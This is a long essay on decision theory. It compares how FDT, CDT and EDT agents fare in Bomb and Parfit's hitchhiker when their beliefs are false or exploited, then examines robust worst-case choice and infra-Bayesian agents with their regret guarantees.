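An FDT agent who believes that the predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion takes Left in every row. If the true rate is one in 100, one in every hundred agents like her burns to death, and her false belief costs her about $99,900 on average. If she instead pays because she thinks a nearly perfect predictor is error-prone, she loses $100.

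She doesn't need to know the predictor's error rate precisely. If she thinks it is one in a trillion trillion and it is really one in a million, she is wrong by a factor of a billion billion, but Left is still the better policy. She does need good evidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. To be 95% confident of that from a track record alone, she would have to see the predictor get about 300,000 Left-takers right without an error.

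The predictor's error rate also has to be measured among people who take Left. Suppose a man predicts nothing and puts a bomb in Left for everybody, and only one person in a million would take Left. He can truthfully say his "predictions" are wrong once in a million times. An FDT agent who applies this figure to herself takes Left and dies. She has used a statistic from the wrong population, as did the EDT agents who trusted published figures about a gene.

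Some readers think the size of the stakes distorts people's judgement of Bomb. One commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, which makes the Left policy better whenever the error rate is below one in eleven. The smaller penalty makes FDT's recommendation easier to accept, but the agent still knowingly takes a $1,000 fine when she could pay $100, so MacAskill's objection remains.

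### What she should conclude from seeing a bomb

Another commenter says that an agent in this position has more likely been misinformed about the predictor, and should take Right. This is good advice for anyone who updates on what she sees. Suppose her policy was to take Left, and she began with a one in a trillion suspicion that the predictor was a fraud who tossed a coin to decide whether to plant a bomb. A real predictor would almost never give her a bomb, so once she sees one, fraud is about 500 billion times as likely as a rare error by a real predictor. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* agrees that anyone who met such a bomb in real life should rethink her assumptions and wonder whether she had gone crazy. The post sets this aside because the thought experiment stipulates what she believes.

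MacAskill's agent is facing an unlikely truth, but a real person in her place would almost certainly have a false belief about the predictor. An FDT agent can't save herself by realizing this. If the predictor is genuine, his simulation of her saw a bomb too. If her procedure responds to a bomb by suspecting fraud and taking Right, the simulation does the same, and she has to pay $100. She therefore goes by how likely fraud seemed before she saw the bomb. If that was one in a trillion, the risk from frauds adds only $0.000005 to the average cost of the Left policy, so she takes Left. She does so even though the bomb is overwhelming evidence that the man was a fraud and that her willingness to burn never saved anyone $100.

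This case is more troubling than the original because the agent dies as a result of a false belief that she has strong reason to give up, whereas MacAskill's agent dies for a policy that did keep bombs out of the box. A defender can say that the policy was still the best one given what she knew in advance, and the arithmetic supports that.

The defender's reply depends on the agent's earlier suspicion of fraud being tiny. If she had thought fraud more likely than about one in 50,000, the Left policy would have cost more than $100 on average and FDT would have recommended Right. Few people could be that confident that a stranger who claims to predict them is not a fraud. For a real person, then, FDT would usually recommend paying the $100, for reasons unrelated to Guaranteed Payoffs.

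### What the simulation saw

FDT's recommendation also depends on whether the simulation saw a bomb in Left. MacAskill doesn't say whether it did, and a commenter on his post asked about this.

If the predictor showed the simulation an empty box, the simulation took Left, as anyone would, and he then planted the bomb by mistake. The agent's procedure can return "Right" on seeing a bomb without changing what it returned on seeing an empty box, so under FDT she pays $100 and lives. She takes Left and burns only if she thinks the simulation saw a bomb as well. If she is wrong about that, she dies for nothing, though the mistake hardly changes her average result because she so rarely meets a bomb.

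*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* closes this gap with a version called Bomb\*. Both boxes are transparent, the agent sees the bomb, and the predictor has forecast what she would do when she saw it. Instead of the $100 fee, Right contains a glitter bomb that will take her hours to clean up. FDT still recommends Left if she would rather take a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning to death than spend those hours cleaning.

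### When she has only the note

MacAskill says that the boxes are open, so his agent can presumably see the bomb. Suppose instead that Left has a lid and she has to rely on the note. A CDT agent's choice then depends on c, her credence that there is a bomb. Taking Left has an expected cost of c × V, so she pays the $100 when c is above 100/V. If V is $10 million, she pays even if she is 99.99% sure that the note is a bluff.

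If the note is a bluff, a CDT agent who heeds it loses $100. Anyone who left such notes on empty boxes could collect $100 from nearly every CDT agent who read one. An agent who dismisses a true note burns to death, which is $9,999,900 worse than paying. But she dismisses a note only if she is more than 99.999% sure that there is no bomb, so the $100 mistake is much easier to make.

An EDT agent also pays to take Right if she is certain of the bomb, but a small doubt about the note can change her choice, because taking Left is strong evidence that the predictor expected it and left the box empty. Suppose that his error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and that he always leaves the note when there is a bomb and sometimes leaves it when the box is empty. She should then take Left unless she thinks that fewer than about one in ten billion billion of the Left-takers with an empty box get the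 false note. MacAskill's claim that EDT recommends Right therefore holds only if she is almost perfectly certain of the bomb. She can be that certain if she sees the bomb, but hardly from a dead stranger's note.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* raises a further problem. If the simulation has to read the same note as the agent, the predictor must write the note before he knows what the simulation will do, so the agent can't learn from it whether there is a bomb. FDT and EDT both recommend Left, and nearly everyone who takes Left finds it empty, whatever the note says. A CDT agent who knows all this may take either box. If she expects to take Right, there is probably a bomb in Left, so she pays to take Right. If she is more than 99.999% sure that she will take Left, she can be confident enough that it is empty to take it.

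The same post describes how an honest note could carry information. The predictor works out what the agent would do if she read the note, then leaves both the note and the bomb if she would take Right, and neither if she would take Left. The post compares this to a ransomware gang that attacks only companies it expects to pay. A CDT agent who correctly believes such a note pays $100 almost every time she meets this predictor, while an FDT agent almost never sees the note. The post describes the rare death of an FDT agent as the downside of a winning policy, and suggests that the word "rational" can't settle whether to judge the policy or the single case.

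### Which mistake hurts which agent

The table compares the damage from different false beliefs, again with V at $10 million. The EDT agent in the table is certain of her beliefs about the bomb.

| The facts | The false belief | CDT and EDT agents | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb in view, predictor errs once in 100 times | He errs once in a trillion trillion times | Unharmed by the error | Loses about $99,900 more on average |
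| Bomb in view, planted for everybody | He is a nearly perfect predictor | Unharmed by the error | Burns, $9,999,900 worse than paying |
| Note only, no bomb | The note is true | Lose $100 | Unharmed by the error |
| Note only, bomb in Left | The note is a bluff | Burn, $9,999,900 worse than paying | Burns, and would do so even if she believed the note |

In the last row, the FDT agent also trusts the predictor's accuracy and thinks that his simulation read the note, so believing the note wouldn't save her.

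When the bomb is in plain view, CDT and EDT agents take Right whatever they believe about the predictor, because their choice depends only on believing that the bomb is there. If somebody has projected a convincing image of a bomb into an empty box, that belief is false and they lose $100 needlessly. An FDT agent who trusts the predictor takes Left and keeps her $100 in that case, but if she is wrong to trust him, she will take Left even when the bomb she sees is real.

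## A rescue staged by the rescuer

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He offers to take her to the city in exchange for payment once they arrive. She has no money with her and he can't force her to pay later, so he takes her only if he predicts that she will.

Yudkowsky and Soares set the fee at $1,000, treat death as a loss of $1,000,000, and let the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once a CDT agent is in the city, paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened, so she keeps her money. An EDT agent keeps hers too, because she already knows that she is safe and paying would bring no further good news. Both can foresee in the desert that they won't pay, so their promises are lies, and the driver nearly always leaves them there. An FDT agent pays, because when she supposes that her decision procedure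 refuses in the city, she also supposes that the driver detected the lie and left her in the desert.

People who would pay lose $10,990 on average, because they pay the fee 99% of the time and die 1% of the time. People who wouldn't pay lose $990,000 on average. Payers do better as long as the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that paying the driver is equivalent to leaving the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. They wonder why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes.

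### Alpha and Beta

The agent in this story is right about how she came to be in the desert. A commenter in an online discussion of FDT imagined a driver, Predictor Alpha, who strands people himself, hides that he did it, and then offers to rescue them for 10% of their income every year. Predictor Beta asks the same price but rescues people stranded by accident.

For someone who earns $50,000 a year and has forty working years left, the payments come to $200,000. Suppose her life is worth $10 million to her and both drivers predict perfectly. Alpha then strands only people who will pay, since he earns nothing from anyone else.

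| Who would come for her | What an FDT agent believes | FDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Someone staged this | Would refuse, so Alpha never strands her | Never stranded |
| Alpha | This was an accident | Pays $200,000 | Never stranded |
| Beta | This was an accident | Pays $200,000 and lives | Dies |
| Beta | Someone staged this | Would refuse, so she dies | Dies |

In the first row, the FDT agent considers what would happen if her decision procedure refused to pay when she saw signs of staging. Alpha would have foreseen the refusal and left her alone, so refusing is the best policy. In the second row, she sees nothing suspicious and pays because she thinks a refuser would have died. This false belief costs her $200,000 and gives Alpha a reason to strand her. In the last row, she makes the opposite mistake, which costs her $9.8 million.

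The CDT agent wouldn't pay, whatever she believed about the stranding. Alpha therefore can't exploit her, but she dies whenever she has a real accident.

Parfit thought that selfish people who couldn't deceive one another would probably do best to keep their promises and ignore threats. An FDT agent who can tell Alpha from Beta does both. Alpha avoids being ignored by making a threat look like an occasion for a promise.

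If Alpha's predictions are imperfect, he may strand a refuser by mistake and leave her to die. Even if she knows the driver is Alpha, refusing is then the better policy only if he strands fewer than about 2% of refusers, because a 2% chance of losing $10 million is as bad as paying $200,000.

### Forty-nine staged strandings for each accident

Now suppose the agent can't tell the two drivers apart, so she has to pay both or neither. Each accident costs a payer $200,000 and a refuser $10 million, which puts the payer $9.8 million ahead. Each staged stranding costs a payer $200,000 and a refuser nothing. Being a payer is therefore better if staged strandings are less than 9,800,000/200,000 = 49 times as common as accidents.

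| Staged strandings per accident | Payer's losses per accident | Refuser's losses per accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | $10,000,000 |
| 1 | $400,000 | $10,000,000 |
| 9 | $2,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| 49 | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| 99 | $20,000,000 | $10,000,000 |

A payer stranded in the desert can therefore be 90% sure that the driver put her there and still be right to pay him. If there are nine staged strandings for each accident, her policy of paying loses her a fifth as much as a policy of refusing would.

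The commenter leaned towards becoming a CDT agent. He reasoned that if accurate predictors exist, someone is more likely to strand him on purpose than he is to get stranded by accident. But "more likely" could mean only twice as likely, and with the values used here, deliberate stranding has to be more than 49 times as likely as accidental stranding for a CDT agent to do better. In general, the threshold is the value of the agent's life divided by the payment, minus one.

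| Total payment | Staged strandings per accident at which refusing becomes better |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 999 |
| $200,000 | 49 |
| $1,000,000 | 9 |
| $5,000,000 | 1 |

His reason is sufficient by itself only if the driver asks for at least half of what her life is worth.

He could still be right about a world with many Alphas. Few people ever get stranded in a desert where a mind-reading driver happens to pass. If the lifetime chance of this is one in 100,000, a chance of about one in 2,000 that Alpha will strand her is enough to make refusing the better policy. People's willingness to pay for rescue doesn't make accidents more common, but it gives Alpha a reason to stage more strandings as long as each one earns him more than it costs.

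But a disposition to keep promises is also useful outside desert rescues. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* gives the example of an employer who will hire someone only if he thinks she won't slack off. Honest bargains of this kind are common, and someone who became a CDT agent to escape Alpha could lose them, at least when she had no other reason to do her part.

### How a deceiver adapts

An FDT agent who learns that Alpha exists can look for evidence of staging and refuse to pay when she finds it. Suppose there are five staged strandings for each accident, and 50% of the staged strandings but only 1% of the accidents involve a cut tyre. Among strandings with a cut tyre, staged ones outnumber accidents by 250 to 1, so she should refuse. Without a cut tyre the ratio is about 2.5 to 1, so she should pay. Compared with paying every time, this policy lowers her losses per accident from $1.2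 million to $798,000, because Alpha stops staging strandings that would involve a cut tyre.

Alpha then has a reason to find another way to stop her car. If he replaces every stranding that her rule prevented, she again meets him five times for each accident, and a cut tyre now occurs only in accidents. Her losses rise to $1,298,000, which is $98,000 more than if she had ignored tyres. Her rule was right when she adopted it, but it now rests on a false belief about what a cut tyre means. The commenter expected concealment to be fairly easy compared with predicting what people will do in the city.

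Exploiting an EDT agent takes a different trick, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe one in which nobody lies. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows whether the rumour is true may send her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if the house is sound and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't, and the letter explains this. An EDT agent pays, because paying would be strong evidence that the house is sound. She therefore gets the letter whenever the house is sound, and loses $1,000 each time. CDT and FDT agents refuse, since paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

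CDT agents are safe from Alpha only because they can't bind themselves. The commenter notes that Alpha might offer them a way to do so, such as an enforceable contract. A CDT agent in the desert signs, because signing causes her rescue. Alpha can now profit from stranding her. She would sign even if she knew what he had done, because by then she is already in the desert. An FDT agent who recognises the staging refuses to sign, and Alpha foresees this and leaves her at home. The same contract would save the CDT agent's life if Beta offered it.

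*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* mentions another weakness of CDT. In a scenario by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), a CDT agent facing a reliable predictor willingly takes a bet that loses money on average.

If an agent can change its decision theory, a deceiver can also trick it into doing so. The commenter imagines a predictor who pretends to kill everyone who doesn't follow EDT, waits for agents to switch to it, and then exploits those that do with letters like the one about termites.

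### Hiding from both drivers

An FDT agent who can't recognise Alpha might try to look like a CDT agent, so that Alpha won't think she is worth stranding. But if Beta has the same information about her as Alpha does, he will also think she won't pay and will drive past.

Partial concealment doesn't solve this. Suppose there are five staged strandings for each accident. An agent whom both drivers recognise as someone who will pay loses $1.2 million per accident, and one whom neither recognises loses $10 million. If each driver recognises her half the time, she loses $5.6 million, halfway between the two. More concealment hurts her if there are fewer than 49 staged strandings per accident and helps her if there are more. She needs a way to prove her reliability to Beta that Alpha can't observe, such as a reference that Beta keeps to himself.

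If many people hide, the result may depend on how many of them would pay. Suppose Beta can no longer tell payers from refusers, and each detour costs him $20,000. He can afford to pick up everyone as long as more than one person in ten pays him $200,000. CDT agents then survive at the payers' expense. This gives payers a reason to stop paying, but if fewer than one in ten still pay, Beta stops picking anyone up. The commenter wasn't sure what would happen to either kind of agent once Beta can't tell them apart.

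An agent who really changes her disposition may still have her old record. If Beta judges people by their past behavior, a former refuser who has become a payer will die in the desert. If Alpha does the same, he will waste a journey on a former payer who now refuses.

Schwarz suggests changing what an agent cares about rather than her decision theory. He would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others, and notes that blackmailers would rarely target a vengeful one. In the desert, a CDT agent who cared enough about keeping her word would pay Beta and survive. Alpha could then strand her as well, unless she was also too angry to pay a driver who had tricked her. His suggestion can therefore make her as exploitable as an FDT agent, even though she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

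### Drivers who would have helped anyway

The commenter's third driver, Predictor Gamma, rescues CDT agents for free out of kindness. He charges FDT agents because he knows they can commit to paying. If an FDT agent refuses, he assumes she is imitating a CDT agent to avoid paying, and lets her die.

If Gamma also asks for $200,000, each meeting with him leaves an FDT agent $200,000 behind a CDT agent, just as each staged stranding does. Being a CDT agent is therefore better if Alphas and Gammas together are more than 49 times as common as Betas. An FDT agent can't get Gamma's free ride just by refusing, because he responds to what she is able to do as well as to her answer. She would have to hide this ability or lose it.

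Another online post describes a kind driver who exploits a false belief about how he sets his price. Derek finds Will in the desert. The detour would cost Derek $5, but saving a life is worth $6 to him, so he would drive Will for nothing if he had to. Will values his life at $1,000,000 and keeping his word at $200. Derek knows all this and names the highest price he predicts Will would pay. He asks for $199.99 if Will follows CDT, but can ask for $1,000,199.99 if Will follows FDT, which leaves Will one cent better off than if he had died.

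Will thinks he is in the ordinary hitchhiker problem, where refusing means dying. He doesn't know that Derek chose the price by predicting which prices he would accept. One reader replied that an FDT agent who knew this would refuse every price, and that Derek, foreseeing this, would drive the agent for free. The post's author answered that Will doesn't have this information, and thought that people often bargain with someone who knows more than they do.

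Will could partly protect himself without knowing anything about Derek. If he thinks drivers may set their prices this way, he can adopt a policy of never paying more than, say, $50,000, and Derek will then ask for no more than that. But with this policy, Will would die if he met an honest driver whose expenses were higher. Whether to set a limit, and how high, depends on which drivers he is likely to meet.

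### Drivers who read faces

A human driver can't simulate the agent in the city, but he may be able to tell what she expects to do there. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, the driver is Paul Ekman, who has spent his life studying the tiny facial expressions that reveal what people are hiding. He asks the agent whether she can honestly say that she will pay. If her procedure will refuse in the city, she knows this in the desert and can't keep it from showing on her face.

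Arbital concludes that agents who follow theories like FDT survive, because how they will act in the city determines how they expect to act there. But Ekman responds only to what the agents believe they will do, and that belief can be false.

| | Believes that she will pay | Believes that she won't pay |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | Lives, pays $200,000 | Dies |
| She would refuse | Lives, pays nothing | Dies |

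The agent who does best is wrong about herself. A CDT agent who hasn't thought ahead may sincerely expect to pay, get her ride, and then realise in the city that she has no reason to pay. An FDT agent dies if she would have paid but wrongly suspects that she would cheat.

If Alpha judges who will pay by reading faces, a false belief of the first kind also keeps an agent from paying him. He strands her because she looks like someone who will pay, then drives her to the city, where she doesn't pay him.

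One commenter under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argued that both CDT and FDT agents would want to make themselves believe that they will pay, and then not pay. On his view, an FDT agent doesn't pay a human driver, because the driver reads her face and doesn't run her algorithm. He later had doubts, since her belief about what she will do might itself depend on what her procedure returns. (If she wrongly dismisses that dependence, she will refuse in the city, know this in the desert, and die there.)

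Another commenter worried that FDT might reward agents for forming false beliefs. He said that an FDT agent would pay $50 to have a temporary false belief implanted that she will pay the driver $100, saving her $50 overall. If the implant causes her belief, the belief no longer depends on what her procedure does in the city. Refusing to pay there doesn't make her look dishonest in the desert, so under FDT she keeps the $100.

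A CDT agent has a much stronger reason to buy the implant, because it would cause the driver to rescue her when he would otherwise leave her to die. She should be willing to pay almost as much as she values her life. If she values her life at $10 million and the price is $50, the false belief is worth $9,999,950 to her.

The implant would also have to remove her memory of buying it, since she could hardly keep the belief if she remembered paying to have it implanted. Arbital's driver asks follow-up questions to catch people who have deceived themselves less thoroughly. He asks whether the agent has really thought about what she will do, and whether she is trying to think one thing now while knowing that she will think another in the city. If implants became common, Beta would lose money on people who had them, so he would have a reason to look for signs of one before opening the door.

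*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* suggests that a person who can't fake trustworthiness may still be able to make herself willing to pay by concentrating on her gratitude to the driver. This costs her the fee, but her belief that she will pay is true, and further questions won't expose her.

The implant is useless against a driver who predicts her choice by simulating her all the way to the city. The belief wears off in the simulation and the copy refuses to pay, so he leaves her in the desert. An agent who plans to use an implant and then refuse to pay therefore has to be right about how the driver predicts. If the implant is cheap and paying honestly would cost $200,000, the plan is worth the risk only when she is more than about 98% sure that he reads faces.

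## Choosing an option that is safe under several models

An agent who suspects that one of her beliefs is false can look for an option that does fairly well whether the belief is true or false. Take the speaker who may be lying about which of two options pays. A still pays $10 if his report is true and B pays $10 if it is false, but a third option, C, pays $6 in both cases.

An agent who is 99% sure of the report expects $9.90 from A, $0.10 from B and $6 from C, so CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend A. Suppose she doesn't trust her 99%. She thinks the right credence could be anything from 30% to 100% and has no idea which values are likelier. Under worst-case choice, she finds each option's lowest expected payoff over that range and takes the option for which it is highest.

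| | Credence 0.3 | Credence 0.99 | Credence 1 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 | $9.90 | $10 | $3 |
| B | $7 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| C | $6 | $6 | $6 | $6 |

She takes C. Compared with taking A, she gives up $4 if the report is true and gains $6 if it is false. If such reports really are true 99% of the time, her caution costs $3.90 on average. It pays off if they are true less than 60% of the time. (Across the honest and lying worlds, C pays $12 in total, compared with $10 for A or B.)

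Her choice now depends on the range as much as it did on the credence before. If she had set the lower end of the range at 0.7, A's lowest payoff would have been $7 and she would have taken A.

Her models also protect her only against the possibilities they include. Suppose the speaker lied about C as well, and it really pays −$100. None of her models includes this, so her set of models is what statisticians call misspecified, meaning that it doesn't contain the truth. She takes C and loses $100, while a trusting agent who takes A loses nothing. If she added a model in which C pays −$100, she would take A. But if she also added models in which A and B pay −$100, all three options would tie and the rule would give her no guidance. She therefore has to leave some possibilities out.

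### Reasoning from a set of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, each either red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the other. Correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix. No single probability explains this. If someone thought black was less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, she should prefer betting on red there to either bet on the known urn. But if she thinks the unknown urn could hold anywhere from 40 to 60 black balls, and judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff, she will prefer the known urn, because that payoff is $50 there and $40 for either colour in the unknown urn.

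Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that someone's preferences satisfy five conditions exactly when she ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of probabilities. Three of the conditions are familiar from ordinary expected utility theory. The fourth is that if she prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same sure payoff doesn't change that preference, though mixing both with the same gamble may. The fifth is that if she is indifferent between two options, she likes a lottery between them at least as much as either. The lottery can serve as a hedge. For example, if she bets on a draw from an urn with an unknown mix of two colours, tossing a coin to choose her colour gives her an even chance of winning whatever the mix.

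The theorem concerns the consistency of her preferences and doesn't specify which probabilities to include in her set. If the true probability is in the set, her expected payoff is at least the lowest one she calculated, but otherwise she has no such guarantee.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes choices that are justified only by caution from those that don't need it. It calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. A is better than C at any credence above 0.6, so preferring C to A is subjectively but not objectively rational when the range is 0.3 to 1. When the range is 0.7 to 1, preferring A to C is objectively rational.

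### A penalty for departing from a trusted model

Often an agent has one model that she mostly trusts. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, surround such a model with others that would be hard to tell apart from it using limited data. They imagine an opponent who chooses the probabilities to hurt the agent but pays a penalty for departing from her model. In the simplest version, the value of an act a is

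V(a) = min over p of [expected utility of a under p + λ · R(p‖q)].

Here q is her model and p is the opponent's. R is relative entropy, which measures how far p departs from q, and λ is the penalty per unit of departure. A lower λ means she worries more that her model is wrong.

Suppose q is a 99% probability that the report is true, and utility equals dollars. With λ at 2, the opponent lowers that probability to 40%, which reduces A's expected payoff to $4. The penalty adds back 4.19, so A is worth 8.19. C is worth 6 at every λ, so she still takes A. She switches to C when λ falls below about 1.32, because A is then worth less than 6.

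The opponent could instead face a fixed limit on relative entropy. The agent then follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, and her set contains every model within the limit. She takes C if the limit allows the opponent to lower her 99% probability below 60%.

Hansen and Sargent's *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* suggests deciding how much error to fear by looking at how often someone with the available data would mistake one model for another. Suppose the agent has checked ten of the speaker's past reports and found them all true. A speaker who is honest 99% of the time would give ten true reports about 90% of the time, and one who is honest 60% of the time would do so about 0.6% of the time. The agent therefore has little reason to fear that the speaker is honest only 60% of the time, unless he has a special motive to lie now.

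The method has a serious gap, because it doesn't protect the agent against events that her model rules out. Relative entropy is infinite if the opponent gives such an event any probability, so he never does. If she is completely certain that the report is true, A is worth 10 to her at every λ, so the agent most exposed to a lie gets no protection from it. Likewise, if her model rules out C paying −$100, she won't avoid C out of fear that her model is wrong. But if her model gives that outcome even a one-in-a-million chance, the value of C falls to about −72 when λ is 2.

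An agent may also have several models and fear that all of them are wrong. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) let the opponent choose a model outside her list, with a penalty that grows with its distance from the nearest model on the list. They call plain worst-case choice "misspecification neutral" because someone who follows it considers only the models on her list. Suppose her models put the report's reliability between 70% and 100%. Under plain worst-case choice, A is worth 7 and she takes it. If she also fears that the list is wrong, and the penalty's weight λ is 10, A's value falls to 5.84 and she takes C.

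Like Gilboa and Schmeidler, they derive their rule from conditions on preferences, which doesn't guarantee her any particular payoff. With relative entropy as the penalty, the rule still ignores events that have zero probability under all her models. Their general formula allows finite penalties, but she can only assign one to a possibility she has thought of.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for artificial agents that can't have a complete model of the world. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy explained that an agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent. No such hypothesis can describe the world completely, because the world contains the agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the same motivation, that the agent's hypotheses may not include the truth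 when it starts learning. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified by allowing a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one.

An agent who chooses by the worst case can abandon her own plan when she gets new information. Suppose the speaker may not turn up, in which case the agent gets $10 and has nothing to decide. If he does turn up, she chooses between A and C. On one of her models he is a shirker, who turns up half the time and is honest 30% of the time. On the other he is a regular, who turns up 90% of the time and is always honest.

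| Plan if he turns up | Shirker | Regular | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0.5 × $3 + 0.5 × $10 = $6.50 | 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $10 = $10 | $6.50 |
| Take C | 0.5 × $6 + 0.5 × $10 = $8 | 0.9 × $6 + 0.1 × $10 = $6.40 | $6.40 |

She plans to take A. Then he turns up, and she updates each model in the ordinary way. A's lowest payoff is now $3 and C's is $6, so she switches to C, even though her plan already covered the case where he turns up.

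*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that prevents this. With each probability distribution, the agent stores a scale, which reflects how probable that distribution made her observation, and an offset, which records the expected payoff from the possibilities she can now rule out. She therefore still compares $6.50 with $6.40 and takes A. The drawback is that her choice depends partly on what would have happened if he had stayed away, although she knows he came. An FDT agent does something similar when she sees the bomb and takes Left.

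If each hypothesis contains only one distribution, the update is the same as ordinary Bayesian updating. Aryal and colleagues checked this in code, and their agent made the same choices as a Bayesian agent in this case.

### How an infra-Bayesian agent comes to take one box

Kosoy told the AXRP podcast that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem and others like it. In the original solution, the agent considers a world where box B is full and one where it is empty. The trick is to assume that she will get an infinite reward if her choice contradicts the prediction. Because she plans for the worst case, she can ignore infinitely good outcomes. Her worst case is therefore $1,000,000 if she one-boxes, in the world where the box is full, and $1,000 if she two-boxes, in the world where it is empty.

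The infinite reward encodes the assumption that the predictor is never wrong. An EDT agent who gives zero credence to a wrong prediction gets the same two figures.

The trick fails when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the agent would take only B if she saw that it was full. The worst case is a world where the predictor wrongly expected her to take both and left B empty. She never sees a full box there, so she never contradicts the prediction, and the infinite reward that would rule out that world is never triggered. One-boxing then guarantees her no more than two-boxing. The theory can avoid this by letting the set of possible worlds depend directly on her policy.

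Aryal and colleagues take this more direct route. In their version, the transparent box holds $1, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor reads the agent's policy with accuracy α. One-boxing earns an average of 10α dollars and two-boxing earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 55%, the same threshold that Lewis's formula gives. In simulations, their agent chose the better policy both above and below this threshold.

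The programmers gave this agent the true payoffs and accuracy, so the test involved neither learning nor caution. The test shows that the program can represent a predictor. The agent would make the same mistakes as an EDT agent if it were given a false accuracy.

Caution starts to matter when the predictor's accuracy is uncertain. With the usual prizes and an accuracy anywhere from 50% to 99%, one-boxing averages at least $500,000 and two-boxing at least $11,000, so a cautious agent takes one box. If the predictor might also be wrong 99% of the time, one-boxing's lowest average falls to $10,000, slightly below two-boxing's $11,000. But tossing a coin to decide guarantees an average of $500,500, provided that the predictor can forecast her policy but not how the coin lands.

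### A test with traps

Aryal and colleagues also compared the agents on a choice between two slot-machine arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also sometimes costs the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agent starts by assigning a probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one and plans for the worst case. Regret is how much less an agent can expect to earn than one that knows the true world.

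| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The cautious agent did about 600 better than the Bayesian agent when the Bayesian agent's belief was badly wrong, and about 39 worse when that belief was right. It did no better than a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

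However, the Bayesian agent could have avoided the disaster without accurate beliefs. The reported regrets imply that each pull of a trapped arm added 9.6 to regret on average, while needlessly pulling the worse arm in a safe world added 0.4. An agent that knew which arm was better in a safe world should therefore avoid that arm if its credence in a risky world was above 4%. The agent that lost 609.6 had started at 1%. A prior that gave a risky world slightly more credence would have protected it about as well as worst-case choice did.

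### What the regret bounds promise

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove guarantees for agents that choose repeatedly and see the outcomes. Each of their models assigns a set of probability distributions to every act. In each round, the outcome may follow any distribution in the set, even if an adversary who knows everything the agent has done picks it. A model's worst-case value is the highest average reward that an agent who knew the model could guarantee against such an adversary. Regret is the agent's shortfall from that value, summed over all rounds.

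They show that regret can be kept from growing faster than the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, in two broad classes of problems. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on the average shortfall per round is about ten times smaller. In one of these classes, where the agent moves through a finite number of states, the best earlier bound grew with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, so the same increase in rounds made the bound on the average shortfall less than five times smaller.

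The guarantee requires at least one of the agent's models to be true, meaning that nature's choices always fall within that model's sets. This is much weaker than requiring a complete description of the world. A household robot could have precise probabilities for its own movements and only loose limits on what people might do. But if C loses $100 when every model predicts a gain of $6, the guarantee doesn't apply.

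The true model's sets must also continue to hold regardless of what has happened before. An act that permanently ruins the agent's prospects would break this condition, so the guarantee doesn't protect against a single fatal mistake. According to the paper, its algorithm for problems with many states also isn't computationally efficient.

The standard of comparison is also modest. Suppose the agent has only one true model, in which A averages at least $3 and C pays $6. The highest average the agent can guarantee under this model is $6, so an agent that takes C forever has no regret, even if A pays $10 every time. If the agent also has a true model in which A averages at least $9, its average must approach $9 to meet the standard. Appel and Kosoy chose this standard because earlier work had shown that competing with the best act in hindsight can take impossibly long in some problems.

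### An act that is best under no model

A common objection to worst-case choice is that it can select an option that is not best under any of the agent's models. Suppose she has only two models of a speaker, one in which he always tells the truth and one in which he always lies. Option A is best if he tells the truth, and option B is best if he lies. Worst-case choice selects a third option, C, if its worst outcome is better than the worst outcomes of A and B, even though she knows that C is not the best option.

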